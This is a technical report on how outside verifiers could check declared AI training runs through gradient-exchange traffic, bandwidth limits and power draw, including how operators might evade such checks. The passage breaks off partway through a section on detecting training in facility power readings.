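# Verifying Gradient Synchronisation in Multi-Node AI Training

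## What gradient synchronisation is and what there is to verify

Gradient synchronisation is a step in training large AI models on many machines. Each machine uses its own share of the data to calculate how the model should change. The machines then combine these results over a network so that they all make the same change. They repeat this exchange throughout training, and for a large model it moves a great deal of data. This is why it interests researchers who study how governments or companies could check one another's promises about AI. An outside party might be able to use network traffic, power draw, hardware records or recomputation to tell whether a training run is under way and whether it is the run the company declared.

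### Copies of one model, different data

For this purpose, a language model is a long list of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts in small steps. In each step, a chip runs a batch of text through the model (the forward pass), measures how wrong the predictions were (the loss), and works back through the model to find how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter (the backward pass). The result is the gradient, which has one number per parameter, indicating how that parameter should change. Software called the optimiser then uses the gradient to update the parameters.

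One chip can do all of this for a small model. In *The Life of a Token*, Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of GPT-2, with roughly 128 million parameters, on a single NVIDIA L40S chip and measured about 105,000 tokens (word fragments) per second. At that speed, 3 billion tokens take about eight hours. They estimate that training a model ten times larger on a trillion tokens would take more than three years on one chip. Large models also need more memory than one chip has. A model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each fills 200 GB, and training often needs four to ten times that much memory.

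Data parallelism is the simplest way to bring in more chips. Every worker, meaning one chip or a group of chips that together hold one copy of the model, starts with the same parameters and receives a different part of the batch. It computes a gradient from that part alone. If the parts are equally large, the loss over the whole batch is the average of the losses over the parts, and the same goes for the gradients:

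g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Each worker applies the same g to the same parameters and ends the step with the same new model. Without the exchange, each worker would apply only its own gradient, and their copies of the model would diverge.

In an eight-chip example from Avesani and colleagues, each chip processes two mini-batches, 65,536 tokens in all, and adds up the two gradients locally before joining a single exchange covering 256 MB of gradient. The operator decides how much work the chips do between exchanges. Low-communication training makes the interval much longer by letting workers take many whole steps without an exchange.

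### Ring all-reduce and its byte count

Workers usually exchange gradients with an all-reduce, an operation that sums a list of numbers across workers and gives every worker the total. In the simplest version, each worker sends its whole gradient to every other worker, so with N workers and a gradient of S bytes, each sends (N−1)S bytes. Ring all-reduce computes the same total with far less traffic. The workers form a logical ring, and each sends only to its successor.

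*On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (2024) illustrates the method with four workers, each of which cuts its list into four chunks. Worker 1 holds a₁, b₁, c₁ and d₁, worker 2 holds a₂, b₂, c₂ and d₂, and so on. One possible order of sending is below. A capital letter stands for a finished sum, so A = a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄.

| Round | Worker 1 sends to 2 | Worker 2 sends to 3 | Worker 3 sends to 4 | Worker 4 sends to 1 |
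|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ | b₂ | c₃ | d₄ |
| 2 | d₄+d₁ | a₁+a₂ | b₂+b₃ | c₃+c₄ |
| 3 | c₃+c₄+c₁ | d₄+d₁+d₂ | a₁+a₂+a₃ | b₂+b₃+b₄ |
| 4 | B | C | D | A |
| 5 | A | B | C | D |
| 6 | D | A | B | C |

Rounds 1 to 3 are the reduce-scatter phase. Each worker receives a chunk, adds its own numbers to it and passes the sum on in the next round. After three rounds each worker holds one finished chunk: worker 1 has B, worker 2 has C, worker 3 has D and worker 4 has A. Rounds 4 to 6 are the all-gather phase, in which the workers pass the finished chunks round the ring and copy them without adding anything, until every worker has all four.

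The byte count follows directly. A chunk is S/N bytes, each phase takes N−1 rounds, and there are two phases, so each worker sends

2 × (N−1) × S/N = 2(N−1)S/N

bytes per synchronisation, and receives as many. Camilli, in *Distributed AI fabrics*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, adds up the traffic of the whole ring. All N workers together send S bytes in each round, and over 2(N−1) rounds that makes 2(N−1)S.

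For a model with 8 billion parameters and gradients of two bytes per parameter, S is 16 GB. With four workers, each chunk is 4 GB and each worker sends six chunks per step, which comes to 24 GB per worker and 96 GB across the ring. The crude method would need 48 GB from each worker. Even with a thousand workers, each sends just under 32 GB, because the formula approaches 2S as the number of workers grows. A party that knows the size of the model can therefore predict the traffic per worker fairly well without knowing the exact size of the cluster.

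Better routing cannot improve on the ring on this measure. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) cites a theorem of Patarasuk and Yuan that in any all-reduce of S bytes among N processes, at least one process must send at least 2(N−1)S/N bytes. An operator can still reduce traffic by sending each number in fewer bits, which shrinks S, or by synchronising less often.

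The theorem concerns only the busiest worker, which matters when reading a counter on a single machine. Communication libraries, the software that turns an all-reduce into transfers, sometimes arrange the workers as a tree, in which sums flow up to the root and the total flows back down. Avesani and colleagues show that a tree carries the same total traffic as a ring, 96 GB in the example, but spreads it unevenly. A worker at the end of a branch sends its 16 GB once, while those nearer the root send more. A reading of 16 GB where the ring formula predicts 24 GB could therefore have an innocent explanation.

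The timing of real traffic is also less tidy than the table suggests. As Camilli describes, training software splits the gradient into blocks and starts reducing each block as soon as it is ready, while the chips continue the backward pass.

### Splitting the model as well as the data

Plain data parallelism wastes memory because every worker stores the whole model, gradient and optimiser state. In sharded training, each worker stores only a fraction of these. The milder variants of ZeRO, one family of sharded methods, generate about as much traffic as plain data parallelism but separate the two phases of the all-reduce. The workers run the reduce-scatter, each updates its slice of the model, and the all-gather then distributes the updated parameters.

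In full sharding, known as ZeRO-3 or FSDP (fully sharded data parallel), the workers gather the parameters before the forward pass and again before the backward pass, then reduce-scatter the gradients. That makes three phases of (N−1)S/N bytes each instead of two, which matches the figure of about 1.5 times the standard traffic that Avesani and colleagues quote from the original ZeRO analysis. For the 8-billion-parameter model on four workers, the total is 36 GB per worker per step, of which 12 GB is gradients, if each parameter and each gradient value takes two bytes.

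Other methods split the model itself across chips, and what then travels is mostly activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes from a particular piece of text. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different chips. Tensor parallelism divides the matrix multiplications inside each layer. Expert parallelism belongs to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many smaller networks, and it sends each token to the chip that holds the expert chosen for it. Avesani and colleagues work out the sizes for their GPT-2-like model on eight chips:

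| Kind of parallelism | What travels | How often | Amount | Usual place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradient | Once per update | 256 MB | Between nodes |
| Pipeline | Activations forward, their gradients back | Once each way per mini-batch, at each boundary | 50 MB each way | Between neighbouring stages |
| Tensor | Activations | Four all-reduces per layer per mini-batch | 50 MB each | Inside a node |
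| Expert | Activations of individual tokens | Four exchanges per expert layer per mini-batch | About 44 MB sent per chip | Depends on where the experts sit |

The amounts for data and tensor parallelism are the sizes of the lists to be summed, before the ring formula is used to calculate the bytes sent. The gradients that pipeline stages pass back are gradients with respect to activations, not the parameter gradients that data-parallel workers combine.

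Large runs mix these methods, which makes their traffic harder to interpret. Detecting an all-reduce does not prove that a model is being trained, because tensor parallelism also uses all-reduce, including in the forward pass. A server that only answers users' questions with a model split over eight chips performs all-reduces constantly. When a worker is a group of chips, each chip normally synchronises only its own slice of the gradient with its counterparts in the other groups. An observer on one link may therefore see only a small part of S, and needs to know the job's layout to work out how large that part should be.

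### The networks inside a data centre

An AI data centre has several networks, and gradients use only some of them. The frontend network connects the machines to the outside and carries user requests, management and monitoring traffic. The compute fabric connects the chips to one another for the computation itself. A storage fabric carries training data and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. Sources differ slightly on where storage belongs. Avesani and colleagues count storage traffic as part of the frontend, whereas Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, follows NVIDIA in treating storage and compute as separate fabrics behind the frontend.

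Links can also be grouped by the distance they cover. Scale-up links, the shortest and fastest, join chips inside one server or, in newer designs, one rack, often over copper. Scale-out links, usually optical, join nodes and pods across the building, and vendors now call connections between data centres "scale-across". Operators tend to keep tensor parallelism on the scale-up links, because it cannot tolerate delay, and run data parallelism over the scale-out links. An all-reduce often works in stages, first within each node and then between nodes, so the number of bytes crossing between nodes can be far smaller than the sum over all chips.

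Gradient synchronisation thus tends to use the links that an outsider can observe most easily. Standard tools can capture packets from the common Ethernet-based fabrics between nodes, as Avesani and colleagues note, while NVLink, NVIDIA's proprietary scale-up link, is hard to inspect without special hardware. Monitoring the links between nodes is still demanding because of their bandwidth. By Camilli's figures, a single rack of 72 NVIDIA chips has 72 network ports of 400 gigabits per second, for a total of 28.8 terabits per second.

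According to Cankaya, a verifier can monitor machines that only serve users by putting a boundary around a pod of a few hundred chips and watching only its frontend link. To monitor training, the verifier needs either a boundary around the whole training cluster or taps on the compute and storage fabrics, which carry much more traffic than the frontend link.

### Operator, verifier and the covert adversary

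The operator, which much of the literature calls the "prover", runs the hardware and makes claims about its use. The verifier checks those claims. How much the two distrust each other depends on the setting. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) considers an AI developer that reports network usage and an auditor that sets the limits. Cankaya plans for two hostile states, where the operator is a government acting together with all its domestic companies and the verifier is a rival government that is willing to use an inspection to steal model weights and training data. Verification schemes for that setting have to protect both sides' secrets, so the operator cannot simply hand over its network traffic.

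Against an operator who will try anything and does not mind being found out, a verifier would need perfect defences. Cankaya assumes instead a covert adversary, a notion from a cryptography paper by Aumann and Lindell. Such an operator cheats only when detection is unlikely enough to make it worthwhile. If p is the probability of detection, C the cost of getting caught and G the gain from cheating, deterrence works when

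p × C > G

The assumption makes random checks effective. Suppose the verifier examines 1% of training steps, chosen at random after the fact, and an examination always exposes a false record. A single falsified step then has a 1% chance of being caught. An operator who falsifies 500 steps has a less than 1% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of avoiding detection.

Several things can weaken this deterrence. An operator can rehearse an attack in private on a replica of the monitoring equipment and use it only once it works reliably. A record may also fail to match because of fraud, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, and p does little to deter an operator who can pass off every discrepancy as a malfunction. Cankaya proposes measuring the ordinary error rate beforehand and agreeing on a procedure of escalating investigation, although the draft does not specify that procedure. G can also change.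 An operator who believes that one secret training run would bring a decisive advantage may accept odds that would have deterred the same operator a year earlier.

### Three claims about one exchange

Suppose an operator declares that four nodes, with one worker on each, trained the 8-billion-parameter model for an hour and synchronised at every step. The declaration contains three separate claims, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

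The traffic claim is that bytes moved between the nodes in about the right amount and at about the right times. A counter that shows 24 GB leaving each node per step supports this claim, but it would show the same amount if the nodes sent random numbers instead of gradients.

The content claim is that those bytes were the gradients of the declared job. It would be false if the traffic were filler, or real gradients from another model of the same size. The verifier cannot check this from traffic volume alone. It needs the data itself or a commitment to it (a hash handed over in advance), and some way to recompute what the data should have been. Sarbakysh and Moskvin make the same distinction between bandwidth limits, which use only the amount and rate of communication, and network taps, which generally collect what the machines sent. Even with a full copy, the verifier has to compare the data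 carefully, because most of what a ring carries is partial sums whose last digits depend on the order of addition.

The update claim is that the workers applied the result to the model. A worker could take part correctly in an all-reduce and then discard the total, or apply it along with a change that the operator never declared. In ordinary data-parallel training, network traffic does not show the update directly. Red Hat's June 2026 tutorial on the training library PyTorch explains that the all-reduce runs during the backward pass, and each chip then performs the optimiser step locally. Evidence of the update appears only afterwards, in a checkpoint or in the next step's gradients, which depend on the new parameters. In sharded training, the updated parameters themselves cross the network, so the traffic provides more direct evidence.

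### Exchanges that happened and exchanges that did not

All three are positive claims that something took place. Many proposed AI agreements depend on a negative claim, that no gradient exchange took place beyond what the operator declared. Sarbakysh and Moskvin give the typical case of a company that wants to show it is using its chips to serve customers and not to train new models.

Negative claims are harder to verify than positive ones. For a positive claim, the verifier samples from a finite record that the operator hands over, but sampling cannot reveal a run that the operator left out of that record. To verify a negative claim, the verifier needs to monitor every link between nodes for the whole period, using instruments that the operator cannot secretly switch off. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's protocol therefore requires the operator to attest that the monitoring accounts for all links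 between nodes and that nobody has altered the readings.

A verifier can avoid having to search for something absent in two ways. The first is to account for everything the machines do. If nearly all the traffic leaving a group of machines matches declared work that the verifier can recompute, and that work fills the machines' time, little capacity remains for anything else. Cankaya's design relies on this idea. The second is to make gradient exchange impractical by capping the bandwidth between nodes. This works because copies of a model need to exchange data with one another during training but not when answering users. However, a training run small enough to fit inside one node or pod never crosses the capped links, and reinforcement learning may fit under the cap because it consists largely of the model generating text, with comparatively little conventional training.

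A recent announcement shows how little a negative claim can give an outsider to check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) disclosed that Anthropic, the AI company he heads, had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Lotz (2026) reported the delay for Axios on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to the key paragraph, which StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and its main purpose is to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights.

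Under that post, a commenter named Archimedes asked whether anyone could know the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend those weeks on post-training anyway, the later stages that shape a model's behaviour. Another commenter expected a whistleblower to come forward if the company were cheating. A third, Afterimage, argued, much as in the covert-adversary model, that a fake pause would lose trust for very minor gains unless superintelligence were only months off.

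Traffic measurements would only partly answer Archimedes. Post-training also synchronises gradients, so heavy all-reduce traffic in December would not contradict the announcement, and low traffic on one cluster would not show what chips elsewhere were doing. The verifier would have to identify the job behind each exchange on every large cluster that Anthropic owns or rents. Amodei proposes outside checks, including embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. These evaluators could probably tell pretraining from post-training by reading a job's configuration, which is not possible from byte counts alone, but only on the clusters that the company lets them see.

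## Measuring traffic volume between nodes

Counting bytes is the easiest way to check whether machines exchanged gradients. It works on encrypted traffic, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that an engineering team could install simple monitors in a couple of person-weeks. A counter doesn't show what the bytes contained, but that may not matter when the claim is that no exchange took place. If a link carried fewer bytes in a month than one useful gradient exchange needs, no such exchange crossed it that month. The method requires that training produce far more traffic than serving users does, and that the verifier can trust the counter.

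### An experiment on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured that gap in July 2026 on two nodes in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each node held two NVIDIA A100 chips, and the nodes communicated over a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link, which can carry 12.5 GB/s in each direction. The set-up was modest, as the two chips inside a node exchanged data at about 32 GB/s, roughly a twentieth of the speed in a well-equipped production machine with chips of the same generation.

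The researchers ran two fine-tuning jobs, which train an existing model further. One trained Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter language model, on web text for 400 steps. The other trained a small Mixtral model, a mixture-of-experts design with 3.7 billion parameters. Both jobs used full sharding across the two nodes, so parameters as well as gradients crossed the link at every step. For comparison, the researchers also ran three kinds of inference, or using a finished model to answer requests. Llama 2 70B wrote text replies of up to 1,024 tokens, Stable Diffusion XL drew images from captions, and a Wan2.2 model produced video clips of about five seconds.

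A small program on each node read the hardware counters and exported them to a central database. It tracked the bytes and packets passing between nodes, the traffic inside each node, and a running total of bytes sent between nodes. The database took a sample every 15 seconds, and the graphs show five-minute averages of about 20 samples each. Gradient exchanges come in rapid bursts at close to the link's full speed, but at this resolution they appear as a flat line.

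Training traffic between nodes averaged about 1 GB/s in one comparison and 2 to 3 GB/s in others. Text inference averaged about 10 kB/s, so training traffic was around 100,000 times higher or more. Image generation, at one request every two seconds, peaked near 700 kB/s. Video generation traffic was lower overall and came in widely spaced bursts because each clip takes a long time to compute. Inference traffic was high only at the start, when the model's weights had to be sent to the chips.

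The text result is less informative than it looks, because the model fitted on a single node and little besides requests and replies needed to cross the link. When one copy of a model is spread over several nodes, the verifier has to measure the traffic entering and leaving that group of nodes. Otherwise, the activations passing between nodes within the group would make ordinary inference look like training.

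### Two alarm thresholds

From these measurements, Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose two thresholds, a rate of 1 MB/s and a volume of 2 GB in an hour. The volume threshold catches short transfers that the rate threshold can miss because the rate is sampled only every 15 seconds. The 100-gigabit link could carry the 16 GB gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model in 1.3 seconds, between two samples, but the running total would still rise by 16 GB and trigger the hourly alarm.

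Spread over an hour, 2 GB is only 0.56 MB/s, so the volume rule is also the stricter of the two. An image service that sustained its peak rate of 700 kB/s for an hour would move 2.5 GB and trigger the alarm without training anything. This did not happen in the experiment, where the images came in bursts, but the cluster had only four chips and very light demand. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore recommend fitting the limits to each cluster's workloads, and their protocol lets an operator negotiate a higher threshold by demonstrating a need for it. A higher threshold also lets a dishonest operator send more training traffic without triggering the alarm. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test research experiments or scientific uses of AI chips such as weather simulation, which could also cause false alarms.

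### Training that rarely synchronises

The obvious way to avoid a traffic alarm is to synchronise less. DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, is the best-known method. Douillard and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and it works as follows:

1. All workers start from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each worker i trains alone on its own data for H steps, updating its own copy at every step, and arrives at parameters θᵢ.
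3. Each worker computes the difference Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ, which researchers call a pseudo-gradient because it stands in for the gradient of all H steps together.
4. The workers run an all-reduce to obtain the average of these differences, Δ.
5. A second, "outer" optimiser uses Δ to update θ, and every worker continues from the new parameters.

In the simplest case, the outer optimiser subtracts Δ from θ, which gives the average of the workers' models. Δ has one number per parameter, so a DiLoCo exchange is as large as an ordinary gradient exchange, and DiLoCo reduces traffic only by making exchanges less often.

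Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained Llama 3.1 8B this way, with each node working alone for 500 steps at a time. The total traffic between the nodes fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Traffic had flowed steadily at 2 GB/s, but now it came only in spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s. Those spikes were at least 150 times the rate threshold, so they easily triggered the alarm.

This was DiLoCo in its plainest form, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it a naive bypass attempt. Later versions remove the spikes. Streaming DiLoCo (Douillard et al., 2025) synchronises one piece of the parameters at a time while training continues, and sends each number in four bits, where gradients commonly take sixteen. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) puts the overall reduction at two orders of magnitude, with comparable model performance. INTELLECT-1, a run on the scale of 10 billion parameters, synchronised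 rarely and sent eight-bit numbers. Its reported reduction in data-parallel traffic was about 400-fold, according to *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from Lucid Computing, which develops AI verification tools.

Researchers have also compressed gradients directly. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite CocktailSGD, a method that shrinks gradients 117-fold by sending only some of the values, in few bits each, without hurting performance in fine-tuning. They expect such compression to combine with infrequent synchronisation and think a total reduction of 10,000-fold is likely possible, though they calculated this by multiplying two rough factors of 100.

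Suppose a DiLoCo run on the two-node cluster takes 10 seconds per step and spreads each exchange evenly over 500 steps, or 5,000 seconds. Each node then has to send 16 GB in that time, or 3.2 MB/s, which is over the rate threshold. Compressing the data to four-bit numbers reduces this to 4 GB, or 0.8 MB/s, which is under the threshold and close to the peak of the image service. The hourly total of 2.9 GB would still trigger the volume alarm. Exchanging every 1,000 steps would reduce that total to about 1.4 GB, and neither alarm would go off.

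Such long intervals would probably reduce model quality. The first DiLoCo experiments matched ordinary training at 500 steps, but on a model of only 150 million parameters. Scher and Thiergart report that when other researchers repeated the method with 1.1 billion parameters, the result was slightly worse than ordinary training at 125 steps and worse still at 500. The verifier can also compare incoming and outgoing traffic. Workers that synchronise send about as much as they receive, whereas an image service receives short captions and sends large pictures. Scher and Thiergart suggest separate limits for incoming and outgoing data, which would make use of that difference.

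### Training under a hard limit

Unlike an alarm, which only reports a violation, a hard limit on traffic between nodes slows the exchange itself, so the timing of samples no longer matters. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that a limit of 1 MB/s would stop a forbidden training run from finishing in a reasonable time.

For ordinary data-parallel training on two nodes, the ring formula 2(N−1)S/N gives S, so each node sends 16 GB per exchange. At 1 MB/s this takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. A 400-step run, the same length as the Llama job, would need 74 days for communication alone. The table compares this with DiLoCo, again assuming 10 seconds of computing per step.

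| Method | Sent per exchange | Transfer time | Computing between exchanges | Slowdown if workers wait | Slowdown if they train meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step, 16-bit | 16 GB | 4.4 hours | 10 seconds | About 1,600× | About 1,600× |
| DiLoCo, every 500 steps, 16-bit | 16 GB | 4.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 4.2× | 3.2× |
| DiLoCo, every 500 steps, 4-bit | 4 GB | 1.1 hours | 1.4 hours | 1.8× | None |

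The limit severely restricts ordinary training but does not hinder a compressed DiLoCo run on a model of this size. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's conclusion holds for the method in the first row, but holds less well with each row below it.

A bandwidth limit slows larger models more, because the exchange grows with the number of parameters. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, one exchange is about 1.34 TB. At 1 MB/s it would take 15.5 days, or just under four days in four-bit numbers, compared with the same 1.4 hours of computing. Even the method in the table that sends the least data would therefore slow training nearly 70 times. This makes a bandwidth limit best suited to an agreement about very large models.

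### The fixed set

Before these experiments, Kulp and colleagues had proposed walling off small groups of chips in 2024. They called such a group a "Fixed Set", a small set of chips that have fast links to one another but are hard to network with other chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the same arrangement as a milder alternative to denying a country or company AI chips altogether. The pre-authorised chips would communicate with one another without restriction, but their links to anything outside would be drastically slower. The paper left the right speed for those outside links to further research.

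Scher and Thiergart specified a bandwidth limit and moved the restriction from the chip to the networking equipment, so that it could apply to chips already in use. A physical switch sets a pod's external connection to either a normal speed, such as 400 Gb/s, or 1 Mb/s. Inspectors can check the switch's position in person or by security camera, without seeing any code, weights or data. A government that leaves the agreement can easily reverse the arrangement, which Scher and Thiergart count as both a benefit and a weakness.

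They derived the limit from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly in pods of 128 H100 chips. A pod had to send about 812 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s. Meta's published figures imply that such a pod reads about 40,000 tokens per second during inference. At 17 bits per token, enough to number every entry in the model's vocabulary, that is 85 kB/s, so the gradient traffic is about 1.5 million times larger.

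They then assumed a worst case in which low-communication training sends 100 times less data per exchange and makes 100 times fewer exchanges. This reduced the bandwidth needed for training to 13.1 MB/s. To slow even that training by a factor of about 100, they recommended a limit of 125 kB/s in each direction, which is 1 megabit per second. The two-node experiment's figure of 1 megabyte per second is eight times higher, although it applies to a node with two chips rather than a pod with 128.

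An operator might also try to split one very large model into successive stages and put each stage in a different pod, so that activations rather than gradients cross the slow links. Scher and Thiergart worked through this case for 128 pods. If the model sends 5,000 two-byte numbers per token between stages, the limit allows 12.5 tokens per second. Hundredfold compression would raise this to 1,250 tokens per second, which is still about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training.

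The same limit would make it impractical to start an inference server, because loading the 405-billion-parameter model at 125 kB/s would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose opening the fast link occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. The pods could also synchronise while the link is open, since two days is a long but plausible interval for a DiLoCo-like method. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a safer procedure, in which the weights first go to a server that the verifier trusts and move to the chips only after a check. If the fast link also carries only incoming data, the pods cannot use it to send their updates out.

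*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that low-communication training undermines the premise of bandwidth limits, since developers can now train with a hundredth of the bandwidth. This objection is strong against a cap that only trims data-centre speeds, but weaker against one close to what inference needs, because a hundredfold reduction closes only a small part of a 1.5-million-fold gap. Whether a cap works therefore depends on how low it can be set before it interferes with legitimate work.

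### How much bandwidth inference needs

Estimates of legitimate traffic have changed a lot. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that a group of 72 current chips serving DeepSeek-R1 would need about 1.4 MB/s for text, which is above their own threshold. Lucid Computing modelled the busiest legitimate use it could, and estimates that a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips would receive up to 6 MB/s of text, or 30 to 60 MB/s if the requests were full of images. It recommends a cap of 1 Gb/s, a thousand times the 2024 limit.

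| Estimate | Chips behind the link | Inference traffic | Limit in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100 | 85 kB/s (text) | 125 kB/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, measured | 2 A100 | 10 kB/s (text), 700 kB/s (images, peak) | 1 MB/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, calculated | 72 chips | 1.4 MB/s (text) | Not given |
| Lucid Computing | 72 GB200 | Up to 6 MB/s (text), 60 MB/s (images) | 125 MB/s |

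Lucid's cap is almost ten times the 13.1 MB/s that Scher and Thiergart thought sufficient for low-communication training of a 405-billion-parameter model, so the cap alone would not stop such a run. The design adds two other obstacles and aims only to stop the training of models much larger than any now in use.

The first obstacle is memory. Lucid assumes that the largest current models have about 6 trillion parameters and sizes each pod, a single rack, to serve one of them. Training a model ten times larger would take about 480 TB of memory, but a rack has only 13.5 TB of fast memory, or 30.5 TB including slower kinds. Every DiLoCo worker needs a full copy of the model, so one worker would span at least 16 racks, and the activations for every token would have to cross the capped links between them.

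The second is a router, agreed on by the operator and verifier, that sends each incoming request to a randomly chosen rack. A message meant for a particular part of the model would reach it about one time in 16. Lucid calculates that each token needs 30 transfers between racks at roughly 32 kB each, or about 1 MB in all. The cap allows 125 MB/s, of which a sixteenth would be useful. That is enough for about eight tokens per second, compared with 12,000 for an unrestricted rack. The run would be about 1,500 times slower, or about 370 times slower if the operator could compress activations fourfold. Lucid advertises a slowdown of at least 350 times.

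An AI research tool produced that analysis, and nobody has yet built or attacked the design. The figure also assumes the racks are mixed at random. If an operator could choose which racks sit behind which router, Lucid estimates it could fall to as little as 25 times, so Lucid proposes that an auditor control the assignment and reshuffle it regularly. The calculation does not cover models small enough to train within one rack. Lucid leaves those to a later phase in which the verifier would recompute the outputs.

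### Reinforcement learning and LoRA

All these figures compare inference with pretraining that updates every parameter. Reinforcement learning does not fit this comparison well. In it, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an informal research post, argues that limits on communication might slow reinforcement learning very little, because the machines that generate and score the attempts exchange text in amounts that a limit designed for inference has to permit.

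The limit still has some effect, because the machines that generate attempts need the updated model as training proceeds. Sending an 8-billion-parameter model, which is 16 GB, takes 4.4 hours at 1 MB/s. According to the same post, developers currently refresh the model every few minutes. The limit would force them to work with stale copies, and the harm to training would depend on how much staleness the method tolerates.

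LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the size of the exchange by freezing an existing model's parameters and training small additional matrices instead. If these matrices contain 0.5% as many numbers as an 8-billion-parameter model, the gradient shrinks from 16 GB to 80 MB. At 1 MB/s the transfer takes 80 seconds, and workers could make 25 exchanges in an hour before reaching the 2 GB threshold. A reinforcement learning run that trained only such matrices would also need to send much less to its generating machines.

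Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not measure either method. They list as open problems whether reinforcement learning within the limits could produce significant gains in capability and whether anyone could pretrain a model with LoRA. The reinforcement learning gap would be tolerable under an agreement that prohibits only new pretraining runs, but an agreement meant to hold capabilities at their current level could not rely on bandwidth limits alone. Scher and Thiergart foresaw a similar difficulty if developers came to use most of their computing power to generate synthetic training data, since that is also inference.

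### Control of the counter

A low reading is weak evidence unless it is accurate and covers every link, and the verifier in the two-node experiment could not have been sure of either. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their version as "trivially spoofable" because the monitoring program runs on the operator's machines and the operator controls everything between the counter and the report. An average developer could easily falsify the figures. The program also read only the main Ethernet port and the connections inside each node, so it would have missed data sent over a management network or a second network card. Their protocol requires an attestation, which in its weakest form is only a promise.

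Moving the limit into separate hardware puts it out of reach of software on the node. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that in 2026, concurrently with their own work, Amodo built a prototype limiter for individual trays, the server modules that slide into a rack. It runs on data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. The operator still physically possesses these cards. Lucid Computing suggests installing two limiting devices in series, one made by each party, so that each party trusts one of the devices the traffic has to pass through.

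Pods could also communicate over undeclared links. Scher and Thiergart note that about 500 Mb/s, similar to the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a pod to join a distributed training run. A small radio hidden inside a pod could therefore carry 500 times as much traffic as their limit allows on the cable. They suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

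## Power draw and chip telemetry as signs of synchronisation

A power meter can sit outside the operator's machines, on a supply cable that the verifier has sealed, whereas a byte counter runs on the machines themselves. Training on many chips makes their power draw rise and fall together at each step, and sensors built into the chips record related changes in temperature, memory use and activity. Researchers have used both power measurements and chip sensor data to tell training from inference, but neither records what the chips sent to one another.

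### Power swings at each training step

During the forward and backward passes, a chip runs close to its maximum rated power. Its power draw falls when it has nothing left to compute until the other workers' gradients arrive. In ordinary data-parallel training, all the chips reach this point at about the same time, so the drops add up. If 10,000 chips each draw 300 W less at the same moment, the building's draw falls by 3 MW. If the same chips fluctuated independently, most of the changes would cancel out and a typical swing would be about 30 kW, because the total of independent fluctuations grows only with the square root of the number of chips.

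*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports these swings in the power drawn by racks of H100 chips during a large production training job. Most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or from one cycle every five seconds to three every second. In the largest jobs, the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts, according to the paper. The engineers were concerned about the electricity grid, because a load that pulses at the wrong frequency can make long transmission lines or turbine shafts oscillate. In January 2019, an unstable generating unit in Florida, driving the grid with about 200 MW, caused an oscillation that stopped only when the unit went out of service.

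A drop in power shows that computation has paused, but the pause may not be for a gradient exchange. Choukse and colleagues had to allow for this in their software, because a chip's power falls when its computing programs end, whatever happens next. Saving a checkpoint also causes a drop. Overlapping the exchange with the backward pass makes the drop shallower, although most data-parallel jobs still have a noticeable wait at the end of each step.

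Choukse and colleagues report that power can fall close to the idle level during the communication phase, whereas Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, model a drop of about 30%. They also measured a single A100 chip, which had no other chip to wait for, and its power varied by only about 0.4% with each training step. A deep, regular swing in power is therefore fairly good evidence that many chips are waiting for one another.

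### Finding the rhythm at a facility meter

Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector that uses readings from a meter on a data centre's main power supply. It follows a frequency as it drifts, using a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. Searching for one strong frequency doesn't work well, because each training step takes as long as the slowest chip needs, and overheating or a congested link can change that time over seconds or hours.

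The method cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each and measures the strength of every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz in each frame. It then picks one frequency per frame so as to maximise the score

V = (1/36) × [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

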